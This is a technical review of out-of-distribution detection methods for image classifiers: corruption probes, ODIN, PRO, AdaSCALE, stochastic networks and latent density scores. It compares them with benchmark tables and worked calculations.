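Some corruptions make CoVer perform worse than using the original image alone. The table shows the average AUROC and FPR95 on CLIP-B/16 when the detector adds one corrupted copy at the weakest or the strongest setting. With the original image alone, the average AUROC is 90.8% and the average FPR95 is 42.7%.

| Corruption of the copy | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
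| Fog | 91.5 / 39.7 | 91.8 / 36.9 |
| Defocus blur | 91.7 / 38.1 | 90.9 / 41.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.7 / 43.6 | 90.0 / 45.2 |
| Spatter (drops on the lens) | 91.0 / 41.2 | 89.4 / 48.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 91.2 / 40.7 | 87.1 / 55.3 |

Zhang and colleagues say spatter and elastic distortion failed because they damage the object itself. Both helped slightly at the weakest setting, which supports this explanation. Gaussian noise, the corruption engineers most often add in training, was almost useless as a probe. Its best FPR95 at any strength was 42.0%.

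Adding more corrupted copies of the input makes little difference. With mild corruptions, three copies (defocus blur, motion blur and fog) gave an FPR95 of 37.8%, and six gave 38.2%.

Since no rule predicts which corruption will work, Zhang and colleagues chose the types for each detector by testing on the SVHN house numbers. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, used one copy with reduced contrast, while MCM used twelve copies, six corruptions at two strengths each. CoVer needs no training, but it therefore needs a set of outliers for tuning. House numbers look nothing like the photographs on which users most want help, so a corruption that helps detect them may not help detect, for example, a wolf when the known classes are dogs.

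### ODIN

A detector can also compute which small change to the pixels will affect its score most. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, ODIN. It changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the confidence:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr), \qquad S(x;T) = \max_i\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

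The detector then uses $S(\tilde x;T)$ as its score. The temperature $T$ is often 1,000, far higher than calibration would require. At that temperature, the ranking of inputs depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the mean of the others. Suppose a picture of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for eight other classes, and an unfamiliar picture has one logit of 6 and nine of 1. At $T = 1$, the unfamiliar picture scores higher, 0.94 against 0.88, because the cat class takes probability from the dog class. At $T = 1{,}000$, the dog picture correctly scores higher, because its gap is 9.1 and the unfamiliar picture's is 5.

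The perturbation adds information about slopes. To first order,

$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\rVert_1 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the score of a familiar picture rises from 0.50 to about 0.75 if the norm of its gradient is 400. The score of an unfamiliar picture rises from 0.50 to about 0.55 if the norm is 100. Liang and colleagues found that, among pictures to which their networks gave equal scores, familiar ones from CIFAR-10 tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones.

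With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. The researchers tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each out-of-distribution dataset on 1,000 held-out examples from that dataset, although they report that the choice of tuning dataset made little difference. When they trained the DenseNet on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as out-of-distribution, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

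In later tests, too, ODIN worked best on images that look plainly different from the training images. Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, cite averages over ten image collections, including several of handwritten characters, in which a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 56.8% with the MSP and 35.3% with ODIN. They also propose a training loss meant to enlarge the gradient difference that ODIN uses. The loss raised ODIN's AUROC from 89.1% to 93.6% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 84.5% to 82.0% with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100.

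The new term is unlikely to have caused either change. It divides the norm of the correct class's gradient by the sum of the norms for all other classes. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this ratio cannot exceed 1, and its weight is $10^{-6}$, so the term adds at most $10^{-6}$ to the loss. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain much of the difference.

### PRO

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turn ODIN around. Their method, PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection), looks for the lowest score in the neighbourhood of the picture:

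$$g^{*}(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

In practice it approximates this minimum as follows:

1. Compute the score $g(x_0)$ of the original picture and its gradient in the pixels.
2. Move every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Repeat from the new picture, up to seven times.
4. Return the lowest score met on the way, including the original's.

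Because the steps add up, PRO's search can change a pixel's value by several times $\varepsilon$, but with the published CIFAR-10 settings the total change is less than one grey level. The robust radius of Yan and Weng measures how much a picture must change before the prediction changes. PRO instead fixes the number and size of the steps and measures how low the confidence gets.

The method works with several scores. PRO-MSP lowers the MSP, and PRO-GEN lowers the generalised entropy score, $-\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma}$, taken over the $M$ largest probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the setting for CIFAR-10, a class with probability 0.001 still contributes 0.50 to the sum, and a class with probability 0.000001 contributes 0.25. The generalised entropy score therefore responds to small changes among unlikely classes that would barely change the MSP.

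ODIN and PRO rest on opposite assumptions. To first order, a step of size $\varepsilon$ raises or lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla g\rVert_1$. Among pictures with the same score, ODIN improves the ranking if familiar pictures have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, and PRO improves it if familiar pictures have smaller gradients. Chen and colleagues support PRO's assumption by showing that one step shifts the MSP of unfamiliar pictures more than that of familiar ones. But many familiar pictures have an MSP close to 1, where the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the probability insensitive to any change in the logits. Their MSP would shift less even if their logits changed more, so this comparison can't show which pictures have larger gradients at equal scores.

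The detection results are more informative. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ResNet-18, the energy score, which uses the raw logits and no perturbation, had an average FPR95 of 48%. ODIN had 64%, and PRO with a high-temperature MSP had 32%. The three scores differ in more than the perturbation, but their order is what one would expect if unfamiliar pictures had steeper scores than familiar ones in this network. Liang and colleagues used other networks and many cropped or resized pictures. The newer figures come from the OpenOOD benchmark, which leaves out at least some of those pictures.

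### Which networks PRO helps

The table gives average FPR95 and AUROC, in percent, over six sets of unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The KNN detector compares a test image's features with those of the nearest training images. The LRR ensemble combines several networks related to the one in the second column.

| Score | Ordinary ResNet-18 | LRR network | AugMix ResNeXt | LRR ensemble |
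|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2 / 89.8 | 32.9 / 91.6 | 25.2 / 92.3 | 21.4 / 93.5 |
| ODIN | 63.8 / 86.3 | 68.7 / 78.8 | 40.7 / 88.8 | 22.8 / 93.5 |
| KNN | 27.5 / 92.2 | 30.0 / 93.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Generalised entropy | 41.0 / 90.3 | 42.9 / 92.1 | 24.2 / 93.2 | 21.4 / 93.7 |
| PRO-MSP | 31.4 / 90.1 | 26.4 / 91.6 | 25.1 / 92.3 | 23.1 / 93.7 |
| PRO-GEN | 29.6 / 91.8 | 19.8 / 95.0 | 23.9 / 93.4 | 23.9 / 94.1 |

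On the ordinary network, PRO-GEN does much better than the plain entropy score, but its FPR95 is still two points worse than KNN's. The two methods are level on the near-OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and KNN is ahead mainly on textures. On the LRR network, PRO-GEN beats KNN by ten points, and Chen and colleagues base their case for combining PRO with adversarial training on this result.

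Their description of that network doesn't support calling it adversarially trained. They took it from a public list of models that resist common corruptions such as noise, fog and blur, and the work they cite for it is about compressing networks. LRR stands for learning rate rewinding, a pruning procedure that removes small weights and then retrains the rest with the original learning-rate schedule. This procedure doesn't require adversarial images. The result therefore can't be attributed to adversarial training. It also isn't clean evidence for training on random corruption, because the LRR network also differs from the ResNet-18 in its pruning. In addition, the LRR result comes from a single network, while the ResNet-18 figures are averages over three.

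The AugMix column is a better guide to random corruption, since AugMix trains on randomly altered pictures. On the AugMix network, PRO-GEN improved on the plain entropy score by only 0.3 points of FPR95, and PRO-MSP matched MSP. That network's unperturbed MSP also did better than PRO-GEN did on the ordinary network. The architectures differ, but the pattern fits the earlier suspicion that a test-time probe has less to detect in a network trained to ignore corruption.

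A theoretical argument supports adversarial training. If the average loss on attacked familiar pictures is below $\mathcal{E}$, then by Jensen's inequality their average top probability under attack is above $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$. For $\mathcal{E} = 0.5$, this lower bound is about 0.61. But the bound does not cover unfamiliar pictures, whose scores might stay just as high under attack.

PRO's advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. With an LRR network on CIFAR-100, the entropy score had an average FPR95 of 52.7% without PRO and 52.2% with it, and the AUROC fell slightly. On ImageNet the results depend on the score and on training. These are the FPR95 values for near-OOD and then far-OOD pictures:

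| ImageNet training | MSP | PRO-MSP | Generalised entropy | PRO-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.7 / 51.5 | 65.0 / 52.9 | 65.3 / 35.6 | 65.1 / 37.2 |
| PixMix | 65.9 / 51.1 | 63.4 / 47.2 | 66.8 / 38.1 | 64.1 / 37.6 |
| AugMix | 64.5 / 46.9 | 63.5 / 47.8 | 64.0 / 33.0 | 62.1 / 32.4 |
| RegMixup | 65.3 / 48.9 | 64.6 / 50.9 | 63.2 / 34.8 | 63.0 / 35.8 |

With standard training, PRO gained less than a point on near-OOD pictures and lost more than a point on far-OOD ones. It did better with PixMix and, for the entropy score, with AugMix, so the AugMix result on CIFAR-10 does not hold in general. Chen and colleagues observe that the same step shifts the scores of familiar pictures much more in networks with many classes, which removes the contrast PRO relies on. Image size may also contribute, because an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR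 picture, and a chosen perturbation can change all of them.

### AdaSCALE

CoVer, ODIN and PRO measure a perturbation's effect on the network's output, while *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) measures its effect on the activations in the last layer before the logits. It builds on the observation that a few activations are usually much larger than the rest, and that these peaks change more under a perturbation when the picture is unfamiliar.

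The method builds on SCALE, a relative of ASH that multiplies a picture's activations by $e^r$ before computing the energy score. Here $r$ is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of those above the $p$-th percentile. For activations of 10, 6, 2 and 2, a threshold that leaves only the largest gives $r = 2$ and a factor of 7.4. A lower threshold that leaves the largest two gives $r = 1.25$ and a factor of 3.5. SCALE uses the same $p$ for every picture. AdaSCALE chooses it for each picture in five steps:

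1. Find the 5% of pixel values that influence the predicted class least, judged by the gradient, and change each by 0.5 on the scale of the network's input.
2. Run the network again and add up how far the largest 1% of the original activations have moved. For activations $a_j$ before and $a_j^{\varepsilon}$ after the change, this is $Q = \sum_j |a_j^{\varepsilon}-a_j|$.
3. Compute $Q' = 10\,Q + C$, where $C$ is the sum of the perturbed activations, with negative values set to zero, at the positions of the largest 5% of the originals.
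4. Find the share $F$ of familiar validation pictures whose $Q'$ is no higher.
5. Set $p = p_{\min} + (1-F)(p_{\max}-p_{\min})$.

A picture with stable peaks gets a high percentile and a large scaling factor, which raises its energy score. The term $C$ tends to be larger for familiar pictures, so it works against $Q$. Regmi includes $C$ to keep the scaling from outweighing the logits. Removing it raised the near-OOD FPR95, averaged over eight ImageNet networks, from 61.2% to 68.9%.

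The activation shift is a weak detector alone but a useful correction. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, near-OOD FPR95 was 79.8% for $Q$ alone, 67.8% for SCALE and 59.0% for AdaSCALE. Over the eight networks, AdaSCALE averaged 61.2%, against 71.9% for OptFS, the best earlier method on average. Its far-OOD result was also better, at 30.1% against 38.3%. AdaSCALE needs some familiar pictures for step 4, but using only ten worsened the result by just 0.7 points on the ResNet-50.

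The gain depends on perturbing only a small part of the image. When Regmi changed all the pixel values instead of 5% of them, the near-OOD FPR95 on the ResNet-50 rose to 67.4%, about the level of SCALE without any perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the method's near-OOD FPR95 was nearly the same as that of the MSP (43.1% against 43.2%), and its AUROC was one point higher.

This work also tests an adversarially trained ResNet-50. AdaSCALE's near-OOD AUROC was 4.6 points higher than SCALE's on that network, compared with 4.8 points higher on an ordinary ResNet-50. In this case, adversarial training slightly improved both methods but did not make the perturbation more informative.

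Familiar images that arrive already altered remain a problem. In full-spectrum detection on ImageNet, AdaSCALE's near-OOD AUROC over the eight networks was only 55%, which is close to guessing, and its FPR95 was 81%. Both figures were still better than those of OptFS.

### Random against chosen perturbations

A perturbation chosen to change the score affects it far more than random noise of the same size. If each of $d$ pixel values moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the first-order change in the score has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla g\rVert_2$. Moving each value in its worst direction instead makes the effects add up to $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla g\rVert_1$. That is $\sqrt d$ times as large when all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, or about 55 times for a CIFAR image, and about 44 times when the entries are normally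 distributed. This is why PRO can work with changes too small to see, while CoVer has to blur or fade the image visibly.

Showing that PRO's search is worth the extra computation would require comparing it with random noise, including noise strong enough to lower confidence by a similar amount on average. Chen and colleagues don't make this comparison. They do plot the score along two random directions around a few familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and it looks smoother around the familiar ones. This suggests that random noise would pick up some of the same difference, but a few pictures are not enough to estimate how much.

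In AdaSCALE, Regmi reports that changing randomly selected pixel values works about as well as changing the least influential ones, and that changing the most influential ones makes detection worse. The gradient therefore seems unnecessary, at least for activation shifts. This result doesn't carry over directly to PRO, which uses the gradient to push the score down, whereas AdaSCALE uses it mainly to avoid the important parts of the picture.

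### The cost of extra passes

A detector based on the MSP runs the network forward once. To find the gradient in the pixels, the system also has to run backwards through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass. Counting both as one unit gives these approximate costs for a decision on one picture:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
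| MSP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CoVer, one copy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CoVer, twelve copies (the choice for MCM) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| ODIN | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| PRO, five steps (PRO-GEN on CIFAR-10) | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| AdaSCALE, pixels chosen by gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AdaSCALE, random pixels | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble of four networks | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Measured times for AdaSCALE roughly agree with the count. It took 2.91 times as long as the one-pass SCALE with gradients and 1.56 times as long with random pixels. The random version can process the original and altered pictures in parallel, which may be why it took less than twice as long. CoVer's copies and an ensemble's members can also run in parallel. PRO's steps can't, because each starts from the result of the one before, so its running time grows with the number of steps however many processors are free. PRO, ODIN and the gradient version of AdaSCALE also need access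 to the network's internals, which a user who receives only class scores doesn't have.

An ensemble of four therefore takes less computation to run than five steps of PRO or twelve copies in CoVer. It also usually improves accuracy, which none of these probes does, but it requires training and storing four networks. In a rough comparison on CIFAR-10, the MSP of the LRR ensemble had an FPR95 of 21.4% without any perturbation, close to the 19.8% of PRO-GEN on the single LRR network, though its AUROC was lower, at 93.5% against 95.0%. Applying PRO-GEN to the ensemble raised the FPR95 to 23.9% and the AUROC to 94.1%, both worse than PRO-GEN on the single network. A team that already has an ensemble therefore gains little from a search through the pixels. If a team has only one fixed network, a single corrupted copy takes the least computation to try, and on CLIP one copy already gave most of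 CoVer's improvement.

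## Noise and distances inside the network

An engineer with access to a network's internals can estimate uncertainty without corrupting the picture. One way is to add randomness to the activations or weights and run the clean picture through the network several times. The other is to leave the network fixed and measure how far the picture's latent representation $z$ lies from those of the training pictures.

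### Dropout, weight noise and random activations

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps dropout on at test time. If dropout switches off each unit with probability $r$, the activation $h_j$ in pass $t$ becomes

$$h_j^{(t)} = \frac{m_j^{(t)}}{1-r}\,h_j, \qquad m_j^{(t)} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-r,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } r,\end{cases}$$

where the division keeps the average activation unchanged. After several passes, the prediction is the mean of the class probabilities. The divergence signal is their variance, with the same formula as test-time augmentation variance but with passes in place of corrupted copies.

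If five passes give "cat" 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the variance is 0.0016. If they give 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the variance is 0.06.

The usual justification is Bayesian. As Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Dropout*, explain, a Bayesian network averages its predictions over all possible weights $\theta$, in proportion to how probable the training data $\mathcal D$ make them:

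$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta$$

This integral is intractable for a large network, so MC dropout treats each random pattern of dropped units as one draw from an approximation to $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$. The approximation is crude because $r$ is fixed in advance, so the spread need not shrink as data accumulate, whereas epistemic uncertainty should.

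Noise on the weights also produces varying predictions. Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, take a trained network and replace each weight $\mu_i$ by $\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. They learn the widths $\sigma_i$ from familiar pictures by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \pi_1 S^2 - \pi_2\log\sigma.$$

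The term $S^2$ sums the variances of the class probabilities over several draws. The first two terms narrow the intervals, and the third prevents them from collapsing to zero. The detector then combines disagreement with the entropy of the mean prediction:

$$M = \frac{1}{\sum_k \beta_k^2/\alpha_k} + \frac{1}{-\sum_k\alpha_k\log\alpha_k},$$

where $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the probability of class $k$. A high $M$ means that the picture looks familiar. With handwritten digits as the known data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar ones, two draws gave an FPR95 of 12.5%, against 27.5% for the best rival. That is an easy task, and the score has a weakness. If every draw returns exactly 50/50, the first fraction has no upper limit, so $M$ treats complete ambiguity as agreement.

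The newest method of this kind switches between two activation functions at random. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026), each unit of an image classifier with input $a$ returns either the usual $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0,a)$ or the smoother $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$, with equal probability. Training uses the same random switching, and five passes give the mean and variance, as in MC dropout. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues argue that switching is better than dropout because it changes how a feature is processed without removing it.

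The methods also differ in how much noise they add. For a fixed input, these are the variances at a single unit:

| Source of randomness | Variance at one unit |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the activation | $\sigma^2$ |
| Independent Gaussian noise on the incoming weights | $\sigma^2\sum_j h_j^2$ |
| Dropout | $\frac{r}{1-r}\,h^2$ |
| Switching between ReLU and SiLU | $\frac14\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\bigr)^2$ |

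Weight noise acts like activation noise that grows with the incoming activations. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) derives a similar equivalence between adding one random number to all of a unit's weights and adding rescaled noise to its bias.

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues prove that the variance from switching never exceeds 0.0194. At $a = 2$, switching adds 0.014, while dropout at their rate of 0.2 adds 1.0, about 70 times as much. At $a = -1$, switching adds 0.018 and dropout adds nothing, because the unit is already at zero. Their comparison with MC dropout therefore changes both the strength and the kind of noise. They also find that switching destroys less of the information each layer passes on than dropout does, but weaker noise would have the same effect.

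### Random activations on CIFAR-10

The table shows results in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the OOD columns, the unfamiliar images are house numbers from SVHN. The last three columns show the ECE on CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise at levels 1, 3 and 5 out of 5.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | OOD AUROC | OOD FPR95 | ECE, weak noise | ECE, medium | ECE, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
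| MC dropout | 93.5 | 1.1 | 84.2 | 27.1 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 26.3 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 94.9 | 0.9 | 91.9 | 14.7 | 4.2 | 27.6 | 26.6 |
| Random activations | 94.6 | 0.9 | 95.1 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 20.2 | 16.2 |

Random activations needed only one trained network to match the ensemble's calibration on clean images. Five passes took about as long as running the ensemble (14.2 versus 13.3 seconds for the test set), so the advantage is in training and storage.

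On corrupted pictures, MC dropout had the lowest ECE under weak and medium noise, but random activations had the lowest under strong noise, where all three methods classified only 16% to 17% of the pictures correctly. The test on these pictures measured calibration but not OOD detection, so it doesn't show whether the variance still separates new classes from known ones when a picture is noisy.

The OOD advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Each method there scores a picture by the variance of its predictions, which discards the average confidence, so the ensemble might do better with its averaged MSP. A single ordinary pass through a ResNet-18 is also competitive. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) reports an AUROC of 91.7% for MSP after temperature scaling on the same pair of data sets, well above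 MC dropout here, and 94.5% for the best detector. The networks came from different training runs, so the 0.6-point margin over that detector is weak evidence of an advantage.

A harder test used a 100-class subset of ImageNet as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Random activations had an AUROC of 86.4%, compared with 84.1% for the ensemble and 81.6% for MC dropout. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 figures as averages over three training runs in one place and as single runs in another, so small differences deserve little weight.

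Averaging over several random passes accounts for much of the calibration result. The ECE fell from 2.6% with one pass to 0.9% with five and 0.7% with ten. Making all units in a layer switch together lowered the ECE to 0.5%, but accuracy dropped from 94.7% to 93.0%. Ahmed and colleagues also share the randomness across a layer, but they do so to suit small, low-power chips. Their method randomly replaces a layer's whole vector of scaling factors with ones, which requires far fewer random numbers.

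### How pixel noise reaches the representation

Noise added to the picture also ends up inside the network, but the encoder reshapes it on the way. Let $\phi$ be the part of the network that turns a picture $x$ into its representation $z$, and let $J$ now be the table of slopes $\partial z_i/\partial x_j$. Weak Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $s^2$ in every pixel value moves the representation by about $J\varepsilon$, which has covariance

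$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J\varepsilon\,\varepsilon^\top J^\top\bigr] = s^2 JJ^\top.$$

*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, contrasts pixel noise with noise added directly to $z$, which can have the same variance in every direction (covariance $\sigma^2 I$). Pixel noise moves $z$ only in directions that small changes to the picture can produce, and moves it furthest where the encoder is steepest. Latent noise moves $z$ equally far in all directions, including those that no small change to the picture can produce.

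Consider an input with two values and the encoder

$$z = \bigl(2x_1,\ \max(0,\,x_2-3)\bigr).$$

All training inputs have $x_2$ near 0, so the encoder's output does not depend on $x_2$ for familiar data. The last layer computes the difference between two class logits as $z_1 + 0.5z_2$. The table compares a familiar input with two unfamiliar ones under weak noise.

| Input | Representation | Confidence | Logit variance, input noise | Logit variance, latent noise | Distance to familiar $z$ |
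|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.88 | $4s^2$ | $1.25\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, (1, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.88 | $4s^2$ | $1.25\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, (1, 5) | (2, 2) | 0.95 | $4.25s^2$ | $1.25\sigma^2$ | 2 |

The input (1, 2) has the same representation $z$ as the familiar input (1, 0), a problem called feature collapse. Latent noise and latent distances both start from $z$, so neither can distinguish the two inputs. Weak input noise also fails to distinguish them, but strong input noise can succeed. Noise with $s = 1$ pushes $x_2$ above 3 in 16% of the copies of (1, 2) but in only 0.1% of the copies of (1, 0).

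At (1, 5) the representation has left the familiar region, and a distance detects this immediately. The network's confidence has risen, and latent noise produces the same logit variance as before. This failure of latent noise is not peculiar to the example. If a network's last layer computes logits $Wz + b$, then noise at $z$ changes them to

$$W(z+\varepsilon)+b = (Wz+b) + W\varepsilon,$$

and $W\varepsilon$ has the same distribution for every picture. Repeated passes can then reveal nothing that the clean logits don't already contain. To add information, latent noise must pass through further nonlinear layers, or its size must depend on the picture, as it does with dropout.

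Input noise can miss a different kind of problem. Suppose the layers after $z$ were nonlinear and the predicted class changed at a small positive $z_2$. Weak input noise around (1, 0) would not reveal this, because it can't change $z_2$. Latent noise would reveal it, which would be useful if real inputs might have $x_2$ just above 3. But latent noise also produces negative values of $z_2$, which this encoder can't produce, and a change of class there would be a false alarm.

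The formula also helps explain why an input probe may be less informative in a network trained on corrupted images. Such training can make the representation less sensitive to changes in the image, which shrinks $s^2JJ^\top$ but leaves $\sigma^2 I$ unchanged. Latent noise might therefore remain informative in networks whose output no longer changes much when the image is blurred or noise is added to it.

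To find out where noise works best as a test-time probe, one would inject the same Gaussian noise into one trained network at the input and at successive layers, adjusting its strength so that confidence on familiar pictures falls equally each time. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019) comes close to this experiment. It compares transformed inputs, Gaussian noise in a middle layer and dropout in a chosen layer, all on trained regression networks, but this changes the kind of disturbance along with its place. Dropout did as well as standard MC dropout or better, even in networks that had never trained with it. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier method that put trainable Gaussian noise into inputs, activations and weights, but its aim was to resist attacks. Ferianc and colleagues found that noise on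 activations harmed calibration more than noise on the input, but they added the noise during training, so their result doesn't settle which place is best at test time.

### Distance from the training data

A distance detector stores a summary of the training representations and runs the network once. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and uses the distance to the nearest class:

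$$g(x) = -\min_c D_c(z), \qquad D_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance measures distance relative to the normal spread in each direction. If familiar representations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of length 2 gives a $D_c$ of 4 in the first and 400 in the second. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts $D_0(z)$, the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which reduces the influence of directions that carry little information about the class.

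The nearest-neighbour (KNN) score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales every representation to length 1, written $\bar z$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training picture:

$$g(x) = -\bigl\lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)}\bigr\rVert$$

This was the score that beat PRO on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

A third option is to estimate the density $p(z)$ of the training representations and treat low density as a sign of unfamiliarity. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, model each predicted class as a mixture of five Gaussians and compute

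$$-\log p(z) = -\log\sum_c p(z\mid c)\,p(c).$$

They tried this at several depths of a ResNet-18. The table gives AUROC in percent. Layer 34 is the output layer, which has ten values, and the ensemble has ten networks.

| Trained on / unfamiliar pictures | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 97.6 |
| SVHN / SVHN turned by 90° | 61.5 | 68.9 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
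| CIFAR-10 / white noise | 100 | 100 | 68.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 4.2 | 9.1 | 73.6 | 72.3 |

Early layers detect unusual texture, such as white noise, almost perfectly. They do poorly on a rotated house number, whose edges and colours are ordinary. They fail completely on the last row, where an AUROC of 4.2% means that the first layer nearly always gave the house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs. Density models of raw pixels make the same mistake, and a shallow representation is evidently close enough to the pixels to have the same problem.

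The depth of the layer also matters for deciding when to abstain. Postels and colleagues added increasing Gaussian noise to pictures of house numbers and rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles. Uncertainty based on early-layer densities rose soonest, while uncertainty based on deep-layer densities rose more gradually, much like that of MC dropout and ensembles. A user who wants to reject any degraded picture would therefore prefer an early layer, while a deep layer would suit someone who wants answers as long as they are correct.

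Postels and colleagues also tried to prevent feature collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input from the representation, with the extra loss $\lambda\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, averaged over pixels. A larger $\lambda$ improved the detection of unfamiliar data sets. It also made the score more likely to flag familiar pictures that were slightly noisy or rotated, although accuracy on them did not change. Tuning the representation for OOD detection can therefore make a density score less useful for predicting errors. The same conflict appeared on corrupted ImageNet, where nearest-neighbour detectors did worse than chance.

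### Density under a latent diffusion model

Density scores may have failed because simple mixtures of Gaussians describe the representations badly, or because earlier studies estimated density in pixel space. Järve and colleagues test these explanations by fitting a diffusion model, a much more flexible density estimator, to the last-layer representations of a fixed ResNet-18.

The best possible ranking of inputs by familiarity uses the ratio of the density of familiar inputs to that of unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, the denominator is constant, so the density of familiar inputs alone gives the optimal AUROC. But density depends on the coordinates. Suppose two points on a line have densities 0.4 and 0.1, and new coordinates stretch the line tenfold around the first point only. The densities become 0.04 and 0.1, which reverses their order. The optimality result therefore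 holds only in coordinates where unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, and engineers don't know these coordinates in advance.

The method works as follows:

1. Mix each training representation with Gaussian noise, $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t\varepsilon$, where $\alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2 = 1$ and $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (almost pure noise).
2. Train a second network $\hat\varepsilon$ to predict the noise, by minimizing $\frac12\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(z_t,t)\rVert^2$.
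3. Use its predictions to define a velocity $v$ that carries a clean representation $z(0)$ along a smooth path to a point $z(1)$. Training representations should end up distributed like Gaussian noise.
4. Compute the density from the end point and from how much the path stretched the space:
$$\log p\bigl(z(0)\bigr) = \log p_1\bigl(z(1)\bigr) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v\bigl(z(t),t\bigr)\,dt$$

One score is this whole expression, and another is the end-point term alone, which depends only on the length of $z(1)$. The third score, called top-$K$ diffusion loss, gives the noise predictor a class label $c$ and compares its errors $L_c = \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(z_1,1,c)\rVert^2$ over the classifier's five most probable classes:

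$$g(x) = \max_c\frac{e^{-L_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-L_{c'}}}$$

The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC in percent on the OpenOOD benchmark. ImageNet-200 is its version with 200 known classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP after temperature scaling | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 |
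| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |
| Single Gaussian, independent coordinates | 69.2 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 77.2 |
| Diffusion, full density | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| Diffusion, end point only | 89.4 / 92.5 | 75.9 / 78.1 | 59.1 / 71.1 |
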